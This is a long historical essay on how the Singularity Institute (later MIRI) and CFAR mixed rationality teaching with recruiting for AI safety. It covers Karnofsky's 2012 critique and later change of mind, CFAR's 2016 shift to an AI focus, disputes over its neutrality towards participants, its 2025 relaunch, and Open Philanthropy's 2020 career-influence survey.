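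The staff partly agreed. They said their attempts to publish in academic journals were a test of this kind, and that they had little to show so far because they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky's programming language, Flare, might have impressed people, but he had decided it solved the wrong problem. Karnofsky accepted that this could be a good reason to stop, but said he would still wait for the achievements.

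### The critique of May 2012

Karnofsky published his full assessment on LessWrong fifteen months later. He concluded that, for the time being, withholding money from the institute would probably serve its mission better than donating. In the first half of the post, he disputed the institute's views on AI. He thought, for instance, that programmers could build a powerful AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which displays routes and leaves the driver to choose one. He thought this would be much safer than an AI acting on even the most carefully designed goals. The second half is about the organisation and includes the objection that its rationality work was a detour.

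The institute's staff wanted to build Friendly AI, or to develop a theory that others could use to build it, but to Karnofsky they seemed to spend most of their time on other things, such as LessWrong posts and rationality training. Yudkowsky appeared to be concentrating on popular books. Karnofsky did not think these activities advanced the theory or reached the people most likely to matter in building advanced AI. He also thought the institute published little for its size.

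He saw one possible justification for the work, that better reasoning among the public would eventually bring the institute more and better support. But this assumed that the institute's people knew what good reasoning was and were better at it than others, and he knew of no compelling evidence for that. Supporters had referred him to the Sequences. He had read most of them, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. He compared them, though, to sensible essays on what makes a good basketball player, which wouldn't show that the writer could play. He suspected that some fans credited Yudkowsky with superior rationality because the essays seemed clever, without asking how much in them was new or useful.

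The best evidence, he thought, would be successful businesses, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or accumulated wealth and power. He supported this with Yudkowsky's own warning against calling anyone a rationalist except the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". He was open to other kinds of evidence but had not seen any.

The basketball comparison is fair to Yudkowsky as a designer of Friendly AI, who has to do the work himself, but less fair to him as a teacher. Many good coaches were ordinary players, and the way to judge a coach is by whether the team improves. The students' progress was therefore better evidence about the rationality work than the staff's wealth or prizes, but in May 2012 nobody had measured that progress properly.

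Karnofsky also wrote that if spreading rationality was the institute's core activity, it became even more important to test whether its views came from superior rationality, and he saw no sign of such tests. CFAR's randomised camps started that summer, but they could only show whether guests had changed, not whether the staff's confidence about AI was justified.

He also expected overconfidence to do harm and believed it had already done some. When others rejected the institute's arguments, the staff often seemed to decide that those people were less rational instead of sharpening or re-examining the arguments. He thought the staff were too inclined to hire people who shared their preconceptions and to take only such people's feedback seriously. He also thought they trusted untested theories too much, which would be particularly dangerous in a group that hoped to activate a superintelligence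 after checking its design on paper.

Karnofsky also mentioned the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. He thought that losing more than a fifth of the budget this way showed a major failure of hiring, financial controls or both.

### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser had seen a draft and conceded a good deal before Karnofsky published it, but in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* he called the complaint about goals and activities "pretty easy to answer". He said the institute had concentrated on building a movement because, until very recently, it had too little money and too few interested people to start a Friendly AI team. Such a team would need at least a few million dollars a year, and enough clever, altruistic people who cared about AI risk that a few might turn out to be "superhero mathematicians". To get both, he argued, the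 institute had to work mostly on things like LessWrong, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and the Singularity Summit.

It seemed to him that the essays and the novel had done more to raise awareness of AI risk than a set of clear academic papers normally would. He admitted that the institute's arguments were less clear than he wanted. Clarifying them took people who could do research on AI risk but were willing to accept a charity's salary and give up a university career. Such people were rare, and there were a huge number of possible objections to answer.

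Muehlhauser thought Karnofsky had misunderstood "rationality" as cognitive scientists use the term. He wrote that it predicts success only when other things are equal, and that research suggested the effect was weak even then, at least at the levels people could reach through training in 2012. Inheriting a billion dollars or being brought up with an excellent work ethic would help more, he argued. He read Yudkowsky's line about the heap of utility as a warning never to envy another person's choices, though a rational person may still envy someone's money, intelligence or capacity for hard work.

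He thought the staff were generally more rational than most people but that they, himself included, had "often overestimated their own rationality". The institute's leaders had often been irrational about how to develop the organisation. He had told colleagues that this was one reason to launch CFAR, because they needed to improve their own reasoning and find out how to produce better rationalists than existed at the time.

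Muehlhauser agreed that the Singularity Institute should test itself wherever it could get quick feedback, but said that forecasts thirty years ahead offered very little. He thought commercial products would distract the institute from its mission, though they might suit CFAR. He acknowledged that Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which worked on similar long-range questions, had more outside recognition, with many peer-reviewed publications and major awards for its director, Nick Bostrom, so the difficulty of the subject could not entirely explain why the Singularity Institute had so little recognition.

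He also said that two former employees had committed the theft and that the institute had obtained court judgments requiring them to repay all the money. It had recovered several thousand dollars so far, and now had at least three staff members regularly checking the accounts and a treasurer from outside the staff and board.

### How far the reply succeeded

Karnofsky answered in the comments that a broader mission calls for a more impressive organisation. Donors can compare a charity that promises one narrow thing, such as a method for proving an AI's goals safe, with its rivals and check whether it delivers. They have much less to check when a charity promises to reduce AI risk by whatever means work best and is building a community for now, so they must rely on the quality of its people. Muehlhauser had offered the Sequences, the Harry Potter novel and the Summit as successes. Karnofsky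 had enjoyed all three but did not find them sufficient.

Muehlhauser had shown that the staff had a reason for building a movement before focusing on research, and Yudkowsky had given much the same reason in 2009. But Muehlhauser didn't say how many supporters or potential mathematicians would be enough, so nobody could tell when the preparation ought to end or whether it was failing. The emphasis on money is also hard to reconcile with the 2011 interview, in which the staff had said they had no immediate plans for more funding. In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote under his old GiveWell post that they had since implied they could use more, but had shown no interest in explaining how. The shortage of people seems to have been more serious than any shortage of money.

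The argument about success ended less clearly. Karnofsky maintained that rationality strongly predicts success among people with the education and security that most of the institute's supporters had. Muehlhauser replied that the studies showing a weak link between rationality and success had been done on privileged Westerners. One reader suggested that both could be right, because psychologists' tests mostly measure obvious errors rather than the most harmful ones. For example, the spin of a wheel can influence people's guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations, but that kind of error rarely does serious harm. Someone could do well on such tests and still run an organisation badly, which would explain the Singularity Institute's record.

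Muehlhauser's defence also risked weakening the institute's case for teaching rationality. If the training makes little difference to success, it might make little difference to research either. He could have answered, as Salamon's story about Jim implied, that good reasoning matters most where experience can't correct mistakes, as with AI risk. But without that correction, it is also harder to check how well the teachers themselves reason.

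Muehlhauser mostly didn't answer the request for tests, though his admission that the staff had overestimated themselves made testing more urgent. A defender in the comments reported that LessWrong members had taken a battery of rationality tests without special preparation and beaten every other group the commenter knew of. But good scores on questions about bias don't show that someone is right about AI, and the members may have been good at such questions before they visited the site.

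### Critics who wanted academic credibility first

Others had already complained that the institute was courting the wrong audience. In 2010, a critic who signed himself Jonah S. on GiveWell's blog argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* that some of Yudkowsky's public claims had increased the danger to humanity. He thought readers could take these claims as an attempt to gain status, and that those who reacted badly would become less likely to work on such dangers than if they had never heard of Yudkowsky. He also said that donating to the institute probably did harm.

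His evidence was mostly his impression of how people react, and he later regretted how he had made the case. He wrote in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* that he should have paid more attention to public relations himself, because his mistakes had damaged his credibility with some of the people he hoped to influence. He still described his concerns about the institute's approach as sincere.

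A LessWrong member called XiXiDu raised a different problem in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*. He could follow much of the reasoning on the site but couldn't judge how far to trust it. He argued that the estimates rested on one another without a firm foundation, and that no third party or peer reviewer had examined them. He asked how many supporters could support their beliefs with anything besides the argument's internal consistency.

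In the discussions around these posts, one commenter reported meeting people with doctorates from leading universities who thought the institute was full of crazy people. This commenter wanted its staff to network much more within academia. Another thought the staff hadn't done enough to ask academics for their opinions, but pointed out that academics had published hardly any careful rebuttals of the institute's views.

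Peer review would have answered XiXiDu better than a rationality course could, because checking technical work takes technical knowledge, as Yudkowsky had argued about physics. But in 2012 there was no established field of AI risk, so a journal editor might have had trouble finding a reviewer who had thought about the subject for long. Salamon and Shulman were already trying to publish in 2011, which suggests the institute saw value in academic papers even while it spent much of its effort elsewhere.

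### The turn to mathematics in 2013

By early 2013 the institute had been renamed MIRI and said that it now did only research. CFAR had taken over its rationality training, and Singularity University had acquired its Singularity Summit. According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), most of the money from the Summit went into a special fund for Friendly AI researchers.

The staff then spent dozens of hours planning between January and March, with advice from more than twenty outsiders. They decided to do less public outreach because it wasn't clear that more of it would achieve much. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was also doing more outreach on AI by then, a new centre at Cambridge was about to start, and MIRI could not match the prestige of either university.

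They also decided to concentrate on mathematics. Research on strategy, such as predicting how AI will develop, remained valuable, but very few people knew enough to do it well, and newcomers had trouble catching up because so much of the existing work had not been written down. The philosophical problems of Friendly AI, such as working out what humanity would want on reflection, were still too confusing to state precisely. Some other problems were ready for mathematicians, such as the Löbian obstacle, which is that a program relying on proofs can't in general prove that a successor using the same rules will be trustworthy.

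MIRI's last reason for choosing mathematics was that it could interest academics who didn't share the assumptions behind AI strategy research. Strategy research often fails to interest them for that reason, but a mathematician with the right background can quickly understand a clearly stated problem and may enjoy working on it "whether or not they think it's a socially important problem". When MIRI posted a draft result on its blog, Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, commented within hours.

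Recruiting this way skips the hardest steps of the indirect route. Nobody has to teach the mathematician to resist bias or persuade her that AI is dangerous. She only needs an interesting problem. But she may drop it when she finds a more interesting one, and MIRI would still need people who understood the danger to decide which problems were worth solving.

The new work was also cheap. In November 2012 four people attended MIRI's first research workshop, which produced a new kind of probabilistic logic. MIRI described the logic as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define its own notion of truth. Twelve people took part in the second workshop, and MIRI expected later ones to cost about $5,000 each. At that price, the $80,000 it had paid Yudkowsky in 2011 would have covered sixteen workshops. MIRI preferred workshops to hiring because they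 let it quickly test different ways of producing research.

This weakens Muehlhauser's claim that research had to wait for millions of dollars. The first workshop took place only a few months after his reply to Karnofsky, and in January 2013 MIRI was trying to raise just $115,000, which other donors had promised to match. A permanent team would have cost more, but the institute could apparently have begun some mathematical research earlier, on a small budget, if it could find the participants. The low cost of a workshop doesn't show whether it could have found them without LessWrong and the novel.

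MIRI wrote that it had largely achieved the short-term goals of its August 2011 plan, and it did not describe the change as a retreat. Muehlhauser said elsewhere that the institute had returned to the AI case once it had a community. Karnofsky himself mentioned in May 2012 that the institute was already separating off its rationality group, so his critique does not clearly explain the new focus. MIRI's reasons still fit his complaint closely, since it now put most of its effort into theory and wanted professional mathematicians to look at that work.

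### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

By 2016 GiveWell's programme for exploring new causes had become the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and Karnofsky was helping to direct much more money. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he explained how he had come to take AI risk more seriously and to think better of the people who had introduced him to it. Many of them now belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. When he first met them, he had associated them mainly with the writing about rationality on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

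Karnofsky had once assumed that any important subject has qualified experts, and that if they ignored MIRI, they probably had strong arguments against it. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. Many of their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or afraid that talking about it would make them look unserious. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI. It attracted a lot of favourable attention, although Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or dismiss it. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's goals with human values was a real problem. A conference on AI safety early the next year convinced Karnofsky that the experts had not been keeping strong counterarguments to themselves.

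Bostrom's success partly supports critics who had wanted academic work first. Karnofsky found the book's message very similar to MIRI's but more clearly and carefully stated, and it succeeded where MIRI's own arguments had made little headway. But Bostrom did not work alone. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that researchers at both institutes had worked out much more in conversation than the book would have room for. Both the people who talked the ideas through and the Oxford professor who wrote them up may have been necessary.

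Karnofsky also withdrew part of his test of achievement. He had once thought that he should become more like people with impressive careers and less like people who argued well but accomplished little. But as he investigated causes himself, his views moved towards those of the effective altruists. He decided that successful people were often too busy to think carefully about unusual questions, or had trained their minds for the work that made them successful. A leading machine-learning researcher, for instance, might never have thought much about the long-term risks of AI. He came to believe that thinking about such a question at length mattered more than whatever good habits come with success.

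Karnofsky concedes more here than Muehlhauser got him to concede in 2012. His new opinion also affected his organisation's priorities. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that AI risk would be a major priority for 2016 and that the organisation was making a larger "bet" on it than on its other causes, though it would not necessarily spend more money on it.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, kept some of his earlier views. He wrote that feedback was still very powerful and that much of the effective altruism community, including the people who impressed him most, gave it too little weight. He also still objected to some of the community's ideas, people and organisations. In the longer document for Open Philanthropy, he added that "the jury is very much out" on what the movement's organisations had accomplished, and that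 it was unwise to bet on an idea merely because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws.

He didn't withdraw the complaint about rationality work either. He wrote that MIRI had dealt with some of his criticisms, particularly the one about its apparent lack of focus, so he evidently thought that criticism had been right when he made it. He praised people in the community for how much they had thought about and investigated their subjects, and singled out Shulman for his broad knowledge and critical reading of the literature. He did not attribute these qualities to the Sequences or to any course.

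Karnofsky, who had been asking for evidence of good judgement, gave the community credit for recognising AI risk early. But Yudkowsky was worried about AI by 2003, three years before he began the Sequences, and he built the community partly to find people who would share that worry. Its members would have been early on AI even if the essays had taught them nothing about reasoning. Karnofsky's change of mind is therefore much better evidence that the institute had chosen an important problem than that teaching rationality was a good way to work on it.

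## Teaching for every cause or recruiting for one

In 2012, the rationality workshops moved out of the Singularity Institute into a new organisation, CFAR, whose staff described it as cause-neutral. They would teach participants to reason and let them decide for themselves which cause to work on. But the institute had started the workshops partly to find people to work on AI risk, and some of CFAR's staff still hoped to find them.

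Neutrality can help even a teacher who has a favourite cause. Suppose a biologist comes to a workshop to decide whether to leave her laboratory. If she suspects that the instructor wants her to take up AI research, she has good reason to discount his advice on weighing the options. She might not have come at all if the workshop had been about AI. Yudkowsky advised campaigners in 2009 to accept losing some of the people they taught, for similar reasons. An instructor who steers students towards his cause can expect more recruits from each class, at least while people trust him enough to attend, but some of them may have learned only to agree with him.

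Neutral teaching can also hurt the cause, because guests can use what they learn for any purpose. In a comment on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, a former guest wrote that CFAR had finally got them to study how to contribute to AI capabilities (making AI more powerful). The guest now thought this had been a bad thing for CFAR to do, and suspected that most ways of improving people mainly help the AI researchers who worry least about catastrophe. This case shows that someone can become better at acting on their goals and then speed up the technology the institute feared, though it can't show how common this is.

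### Two ideas of what CFAR was for

CFAR's founders had different aims for it. Julia Galef and Valentine Smith joined in 2012 intending to create a cause-neutral organisation. Salamon recalls in *What's going on at CFAR?* that she wanted to give people who worked on AI risk a community where they would feel less alienated from their surroundings.

The first camps of 2012, held while CFAR was still legally part of the institute, included a class or two on AI safety. CFAR then dropped the subject from its official programme, but it remained one of Salamon's main motives. She has said that this showed mostly in her efforts to keep control of the organisation and to include subjects such as Bayes' theorem in the curriculum. Bayes' theorem belongs in any course on evidence, so guests would have had no reason to object to it. But a founder who wanted it taught because it might help with AI would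 judge the rest of the curriculum by that standard too.

Guests could not easily see these differences between the staff. Leah, who taught and developed classes at CFAR for a year, wrote in a comment on Salamon's 2025 post that some of her colleagues clearly saw the job as their best way to reduce existential risk. She had other reasons for working there and used to tell people she taught "defensive driving for your brain".

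Concern about AI affected the workshops mainly through which guests the staff paid attention to. Salamon says she was frightened about AI all the time, and that although she tried to put this aside and take an interest in the people in front of her, she was also there to make progress on AI risk. She thought the guests most worth talking to and inviting back were those with mathematical or programming ability who thought in ways that suited MIRI. She also favoured people who might donate, organise other alumni or spread the community's ideas. She was too tired to pay much attention to people who were good at making things or had an unfamiliar way of doing research. Instructors can teach everyone the same class and still show which ambitions they admire through their choice of whom to sit with at dinner.

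CFAR's funding also depended on people who cared about AI. According to Salamon, a large majority of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from donors worried about AI risk. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, for other AI safety work, or because they thought it would help in some other way. A significant part of the workshop fees came from effective altruists, who objected less to paying $3,900 because they had heard that CFAR would make them better at doing good. Most donors would have been disappointed if CFAR had produced excellent reasoners who all went into medicine, even though it would have kept its promise to the guests.

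### Programmes with a declared purpose

CFAR ran some programmes that were openly about AI. In July 2015 it ran the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program for MIRI, and invited people who might be able to do technical research on making a highly capable AI safe. Over three weeks, participants learned CFAR's usual techniques and practised reasoning about philosophically confusing problems. They also studied the long-term effects of AI and technical subjects such as decision theory, and tried some research. Applicants could see from the name and the stated aim whose research they were training for. CFAR later held workshops for machine-learning researchers and workshops on AI safety strategy, before it announced any change of mission.

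The AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, which began in 2018, were more explicitly intended for recruiting. A former colleague of Salamon's wrote in the discussion of *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that they were recruitment programmes for MIRI and were described that way on the website. The colleague believed that all or most participants had passed a technical interview before being invited. Participants spent about a quarter of the time on Circling, in which people sit together and talk about what they are feeling and noticing in one another at that moment. They spent the rest on rationality exercises and discussions of AI risk and possible research.

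At the workshops, staff assessed the participants, who were also deciding whether they liked the staff. The workshops were also meant to introduce newcomers to the culture of MIRI and the rationality community. At the same time, staff tried to help participants with philosophical confusions and inner conflicts for the participants' own sake. The former colleague remembered that it could feel callous to spend days in personal conversation with someone and then decide fairly quickly, in a staff meeting, not to select them.

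This colleague thought the staff had managed the tension well and knew of no participant they had exploited or treated badly. The colleague said that most people had a good experience whether or not MIRI hired them, and that the others mainly felt they had wasted their time. The colleague acknowledged that there could have been problems nobody had mentioned.

Applicants knew that MIRI might hire them and could stay away, which made these workshops more honest than an ordinary course whose teachers were secretly recruiting. But applicants were still under pressure, because in a Circling session they were supposed to be open about doubts and private troubles that they could have kept to themselves in a normal interview. Some of the people listening would help decide whether to hire them. An applicant who thought MIRI's case for AI risk was weak had to choose between being honest, as the workshop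 taught, and making a good impression.

### The decision of December 2016

CFAR gave up its neutrality between causes before those workshops began. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) announced on 3 December that CFAR's aim was now explicitly AI safety. She wanted a clear, simple mission, and compared the change to the one Muehlhauser had made at the Singularity Institute, where he had replaced chaos with a structure people could understand.

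Her main argument was that AI safety lacked good collective thinking more than it lacked supporters. Creating a safe AI was a research problem, and nobody yet had opinions that others could simply copy and so solve it. CFAR would therefore spread thinking skills instead of its staff's current views. Salamon called this "Brier-boosting", after the score for forecasts, and contrasted it with "signal-boosting", or getting more people to repeat a message. (A reader pointed out that a lower Brier score is better, so boosting it would make people's forecasts worse.)

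She proposed focusing on AI researchers and graduate students who cared about safety, effective altruists choosing careers, and people seriously interested in how thinking works. She asked readers whether they would rather have bad rationality skills themselves or be killed by a scientist or policymaker with bad rationality skills.

This plan differed from the one Yudkowsky described in 2009, when he hoped to teach a wide audience and then recruit some of them. Salamon was now looking for people who already worked on AI risk, or were close to doing so, and hoped to make them think better. Since most of these students already worried about AI, whether better reasoning led people to that worry mattered much less than whether CFAR could improve the reasoning of people who were already good at it. Its 2015 study had found no clear evidence of such an improvement.

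One reader made the related objection that the people most likely to affect AI safety know a lot about AI, and that anyone who has learned that much is unlikely to be badly lacking in rationality. Another replied that success in AI mostly requires intelligence and a certain kind of curiosity, and that plenty of very intelligent people hardly ever examine their own thinking. A third offered an anecdote from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had been writing a textbook on judgement with a team of experts. The team guessed the book would take about two years. Then one member admitted that about 40% of similar teams he knew of had given up, and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years to finish the book.

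Kahneman's story is good evidence that experts make elementary mistakes outside the narrow tasks they are trained for. But Kahneman fell for the planning fallacy even though he had helped to discover it, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to teach people to avoid it in a few days. A sceptic in the same discussion said that if CFAR could reliably reduce the planning fallacy, it could make a fortune from the software industry.

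Salamon planned for CFAR to continue its ordinary workshops for everybody else, with about the same amount of development work but less direct focus. Her reasons were that an independent community of people interested in rationality would improve the teaching and that CFAR still needed the fees.

### Supporters of AI safety who wanted neutrality kept

On 12 December, Salamon answered the complaints in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*. Many of the people who complained agreed with her about AI. Several had told her that they considered AI safety incredibly important and that CFAR should therefore stay neutral, so that it could attract people who would be wary of an explicit focus on AI.

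One of these wary people, a guest at that year's May workshop, wrote in a comment on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that they had been willing to come partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. They strongly supported rationality as a project but were very sceptical of much of MIRI's work. They were also embarrassed by the public image of AI safety, and doubted that they were alone.

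A hypothetical example shows why an AI safety campaigner might want workshop guests who don't already plan to work on AI safety. Suppose a neutral workshop series attracts 100 guests, of whom 5 already have such plans, and persuades 5% of the rest. That adds about 5 people. If CFAR announces an AI focus, perhaps 40 of the next 100 guests already plan to work on AI safety, and persuading 5% of the other 60 adds only 3. The second series would appear far more successful, with 43 alumni in AI safety against 10, even though it persuaded fewer people to enter the field. Salamon could accept this arithmetic and still prefer the second series, because she hoped to improve the work of all 43.

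Another reader worried that teachers in an organisation devoted to AI safety would pressure guests more to accept that AI safety was important, instead of letting them think it through. The reader also thought the community had grown large enough to support two organisations, and compared the split to Open Philanthropy's from GiveWell. Salamon guessed there wasn't enough money or staff to run a good general rationality organisation as well.

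The fullest objection came from a donor who had attended one of the first minicamps in 2011 and was by then a lawyer working on homelessness. The donor worried that if CFAR's staff worked and socialised almost entirely with people who cared about AI risk, they would be tempted to discover and promote only the methods of reasoning that supported that concern. They would also miss techniques that people with different minds and interests might have invented.

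The donor added that AI risk is an especially bad subject for testing such techniques. Anyone can check the average global temperature to see whether a campaign against global warming is succeeding, but only a technical expert could begin to judge progress on AI safety. If CFAR trained those experts and they came to see it as a source of wisdom, few might be left to point out that it was failing.

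The lawyer had no objection to separate seminars for AI researchers, but saw little to gain from CFAR spending all of its effort on them instead of about half. That might mean four seminars a quarter instead of two, and the lawyer thought losing outside ideas would do more harm than the two extra seminars would do good. This comparison exaggerated the change, since Salamon had said the general workshops would continue. A defender of the change answered that a shared goal would also have the important benefit of making cooperation easier. If everyone in a group knows that all the others are committed to AI safety, and knows that they know it, people can make plans that rely on one another. The lawyer still preferred a broader focus and saw no good way to settle the disagreement.

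The lawyer expected to stop making modest yearly donations to CFAR. Another donor, who had long suspected that CFAR favoured certain causes, had already stopped and promised to give more than before to any truly neutral organisation that replaced it. At least one supporter said they would continue to give. None of them said how much they gave, so the comments don't show whether CFAR lost or gained money overall. The change probably cost it little, since most of its donations came from people worried about AI.

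### What Salamon promised to keep

Salamon thought CFAR could keep much of what people valued in neutrality. In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, she promised that staff would try to give students any information they would want, even if the staff thought it likely to mislead them. Staff would also introduce students to skilled thinkers with other views and let the students develop their own values and arguments. She also proposed that staff do nothing that "would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known".

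This is a demanding test, and CFAR's main workshops may not have passed it. Salamon later wrote that she had valued guests largely for their possible use to AI safety. If she had told them so on the first evening, the biologist might well have talked less openly about her career, or wondered why an instructor was so interested in the programmer beside her.

Salamon acknowledged in a footnote that she had "goofed this up" with some of her colleagues, most notably Galef and Smith. She blamed poor planning rather than deception, and compared it to promising a friend a project by Tuesday and not finishing it. She expected to do better with a simpler mission.

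When Zolayvar (2016), in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, invited comments on the change in CFAR's mission, Salamon replied that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but added that she hadn't worked out how to say this clearly. The phrase sounds contradictory, but it resembles Yudkowsky's position in 2009. Both thought that teaching rationality would serve their cause best if the teachers cared about rationality itself, and neither explained what a teacher should do when a promising student reasons well and decides not to work on AI safety.

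### "Narrative Syncing"

Around 2020 Salamon changed her mind about how she had been running CFAR, and the organisation stopped its regular workshops. One of her attempts to explain the change is "Narrative Syncing", a 2022 LessWrong essay that distinguishes statements that share information from statements meant to get a group to tell the same story. When a child on a beach says that the sand is lava, she is making the second kind of statement, and everyone understands that she is proposing a game.

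The trouble comes when people can't tell which kind of statement they are hearing. Suppose a student asks an instructor which career would do the most good, and he answers "AI safety". If he is reporting a conclusion, she can ask for his evidence and perhaps find a mistake in it. If he is telling her what people in the community are expected to say, further questions will seem rude, and she may repeat the answer without any reason to believe it and be no better at working out the next one for herself.

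In a footnote to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, Salamon wrote that there had been too much of this sort of thing in her work with CFAR and in her recruiting for MIRI. If she was right, steering had damaged the skill she wanted to spread in 2016, and CFAR had been boosting a signal after all.

She was more specific at the end of 2025, in *What's going on at CFAR?*. Many guests had come so that CFAR could make them more rational and therefore better effective altruists, and the staff had sometimes wanted them there for much the same reason. She now regarded this as doing something "to" people. She also thought she and her colleagues had claimed more authority than they deserved and had helped make the alumni community narrower. She feared that guests who got used to following odd instructions about their own minds because this would somehow help with AI risk might later defer to a cult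 leader.

Salamon also said that when someone argued in public that CFAR should act differently, she used to feel that she had to change course, refute them, or make sure such people had less to say next time, for instance by withholding information about how CFAR worked. This matters when judging CFAR's disclosure, because guests and donors could object only to purposes they knew about.

### The dispute over participants' interests

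Not everyone accepted that Salamon had identified the main problem. Duncan Sabien, who had been CFAR's curriculum director and written its handbook before leaving in 2019, said in a comment on the 2025 announcement that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending. He didn't trust some of the people running the new workshops, though he had had no dealings with CFAR since leaving and said he couldn't confidently predict what the workshops would be like.

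Sabien wrote that he had directly observed certain staff members who had various agendas, often unstated, and might rank participants' interests second, third or lower. He said that for more than 95% of participants this did not seem to have been a problem. He alleged that in the remaining cases, staff who thought they could make use of someone might try to manoeuvre that person for their own ends. He later specified that he did not mean only agendas about AI.

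Salamon rejected the charge, for herself and for everyone else on the team. She wrote that she had felt a duty of care towards participants and still did. When she had an agenda that affected how she dealt with a particular participant, such as recruiting for AI safety, she had "generally shared it with them". She said the mistake she had been trying to correct concerned narrative syncing and the way she had set up the community, not a failure to be honest or kind to individuals. The former colleague who described AI Risk for Computer Scientists said this broadly matched their experience.

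One reader said that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than people who hide it, though others trust them more. Salamon agreed that disclosure doesn't make anyone neutral, and that people aren't reliable judges of their own intentions.

Sabien didn't name the staff members or describe any incident, partly because he didn't want to damage the community needlessly. Another reader urged him to give details, arguing that nobody can answer a general accusation and that people might gossip about it for years. Sabien replied that he was being as specific as he could. Outsiders therefore can't check the charge. Nor can they dismiss it because guests were happy, since his own figure implies that nearly all of them were. Salamon's denial is stronger evidence about her own intentions than about what each of her colleagues did over eight years, and the word "generally"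 allows for exceptions.

She did say that she had harmed some people, mostly not guests at the main workshops, by trying to engage with parts of their minds that weren't ready for outside pressure. Many of these people were desperate to be useful to AI safety, and some stayed in painful jobs at CFAR or MIRI because they felt their lives wouldn't matter if they left.

### The reopened CFAR

CFAR held its first main workshop under the new approach in California from 5 to 9 November 2025. About a third of the teaching was new. Salamon wanted the workshop to feel like a convention of hobbyists from several schools of thought, and asked guests to bring their own ideas. The fee now depended on income and ranged from $2,000 to $5,000. All the instructors worked very part-time, partly because she thought staff with other work and sources of meaning would find it easier to admit that CFAR should change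 or close.

She also changed its purpose. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, she wrote that CFAR's plans no longer start from a wish to recruit people to AI safety or persuade them to support better AI policy. It has no active programme to raise the sanity waterline either. Its staff want to explore with guests how people form true beliefs, where their goals come from and what is worth their attention. She said her own motives were more complicated and "do and don't relate to AI safety". One reader had already asked whether the workshops would serve any values that she would not allow AI to override.

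The published results from November are mostly impressions. Salamon felt relaxed around the guests, and another instructor, Jack Carroll, said he had liked them for the first time instead of feeling at war with them. The guests' favourite activity was Questing, in which one person worked on anything they liked for about ten minutes while a partner helped as directed, and then the two swapped roles. Salamon recalled that similar exercises used to leave many people feeling hurried or attacked. These are encouraging signs that staff were putting less pressure on guests, but they come from people who badly wanted the problem solved, and they don't show whether anybody reasoned better.

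The workshop lost about $28,400. CFAR had about $129,000 at the end of 2025, enough for roughly four months, and expected the following net costs for 2026.

| Item | Net cost in 2026 |
|---|---|
| About four workshops | $130,600 |
| General administration | $72,000 |
| Developing classes | $25,000 |
| Its venue in Bodega Bay, California | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| **Total** | **about $248,000 to $278,000** |

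The first of the year's four workshops was due to run near Austin, Texas, from 21 to 25 January, and CFAR had not yet announced the dates of the others. Salamon hoped to raise $200,000, preferably from people who had benefited from CFAR or wanted to take part in what it was trying to do. She discouraged people from donating because they believed others had already verified that CFAR was an efficient way to do good. Before 2020, CFAR had raised most of its donations by offering donors recruits for AI safety. Salamon no longer made that offer, and she did not yet know whether the new approach could pay for itself. If it couldn't, she planned to close CFAR rather than return to recruiting for AI safety.

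## How many researchers the bet produced

Before 2020, most of CFAR's donors gave money to get more people working on AI risk. It is hard to say how many people their donations brought into the field, because someone who changes career has often read several authors, talked to friends and dealt with more than one organisation, all of which can claim credit. The most careful attempt to divide the credit is a survey Open Philanthropy ran in autumn 2020.

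### Open Philanthropy's survey

*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) covers responses from 217 of the 242 people Open Philanthropy invited. Most of them did or were interested in longtermist work, which is meant to benefit the far future and includes AI safety research, AI policy and pandemic prevention. Rose and a colleague, Claire Zabel, had asked advisers in these fields to name people whose careers looked especially valuable and who had come to their attention since mid-2017. Some advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about, which may have tilted the sample towards people those organisations knew.

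This sample consists of success stories, because no adviser would have listed somebody who came to a CFAR workshop, disliked it and went back to physics. Rose thinks that most of the influences people reported date from 2015 to 2018, when CFAR was running workshops regularly. Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences years earlier, so the survey probably missed many of the first people the Sequences brought in.

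Respondents began with an open question. Rose asked them to think back to their teens and list whatever had raised the good they expected to do above that of people with similar abilities and backgrounds, such as their siblings or classmates. They then picked the four most important items. Later they rated 34 named influences. An influence earned 1 point from someone it had slightly helped, 3 from someone it had helped, and 10 from someone it had helped a lot. It lost the same amounts for hindering people. Rose multiplied each rating by a weight, which was a rough guess at the value of the respondent's career:

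score of an influence = sum of (weight × rating) over all respondents

CFAR gains 200 points if someone with a weight of 20 says it helped a lot, and loses 100 if someone with a weight of 100 says it slightly hindered them. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers chose the weights, so a high score means an influence helped people they already thought well of.

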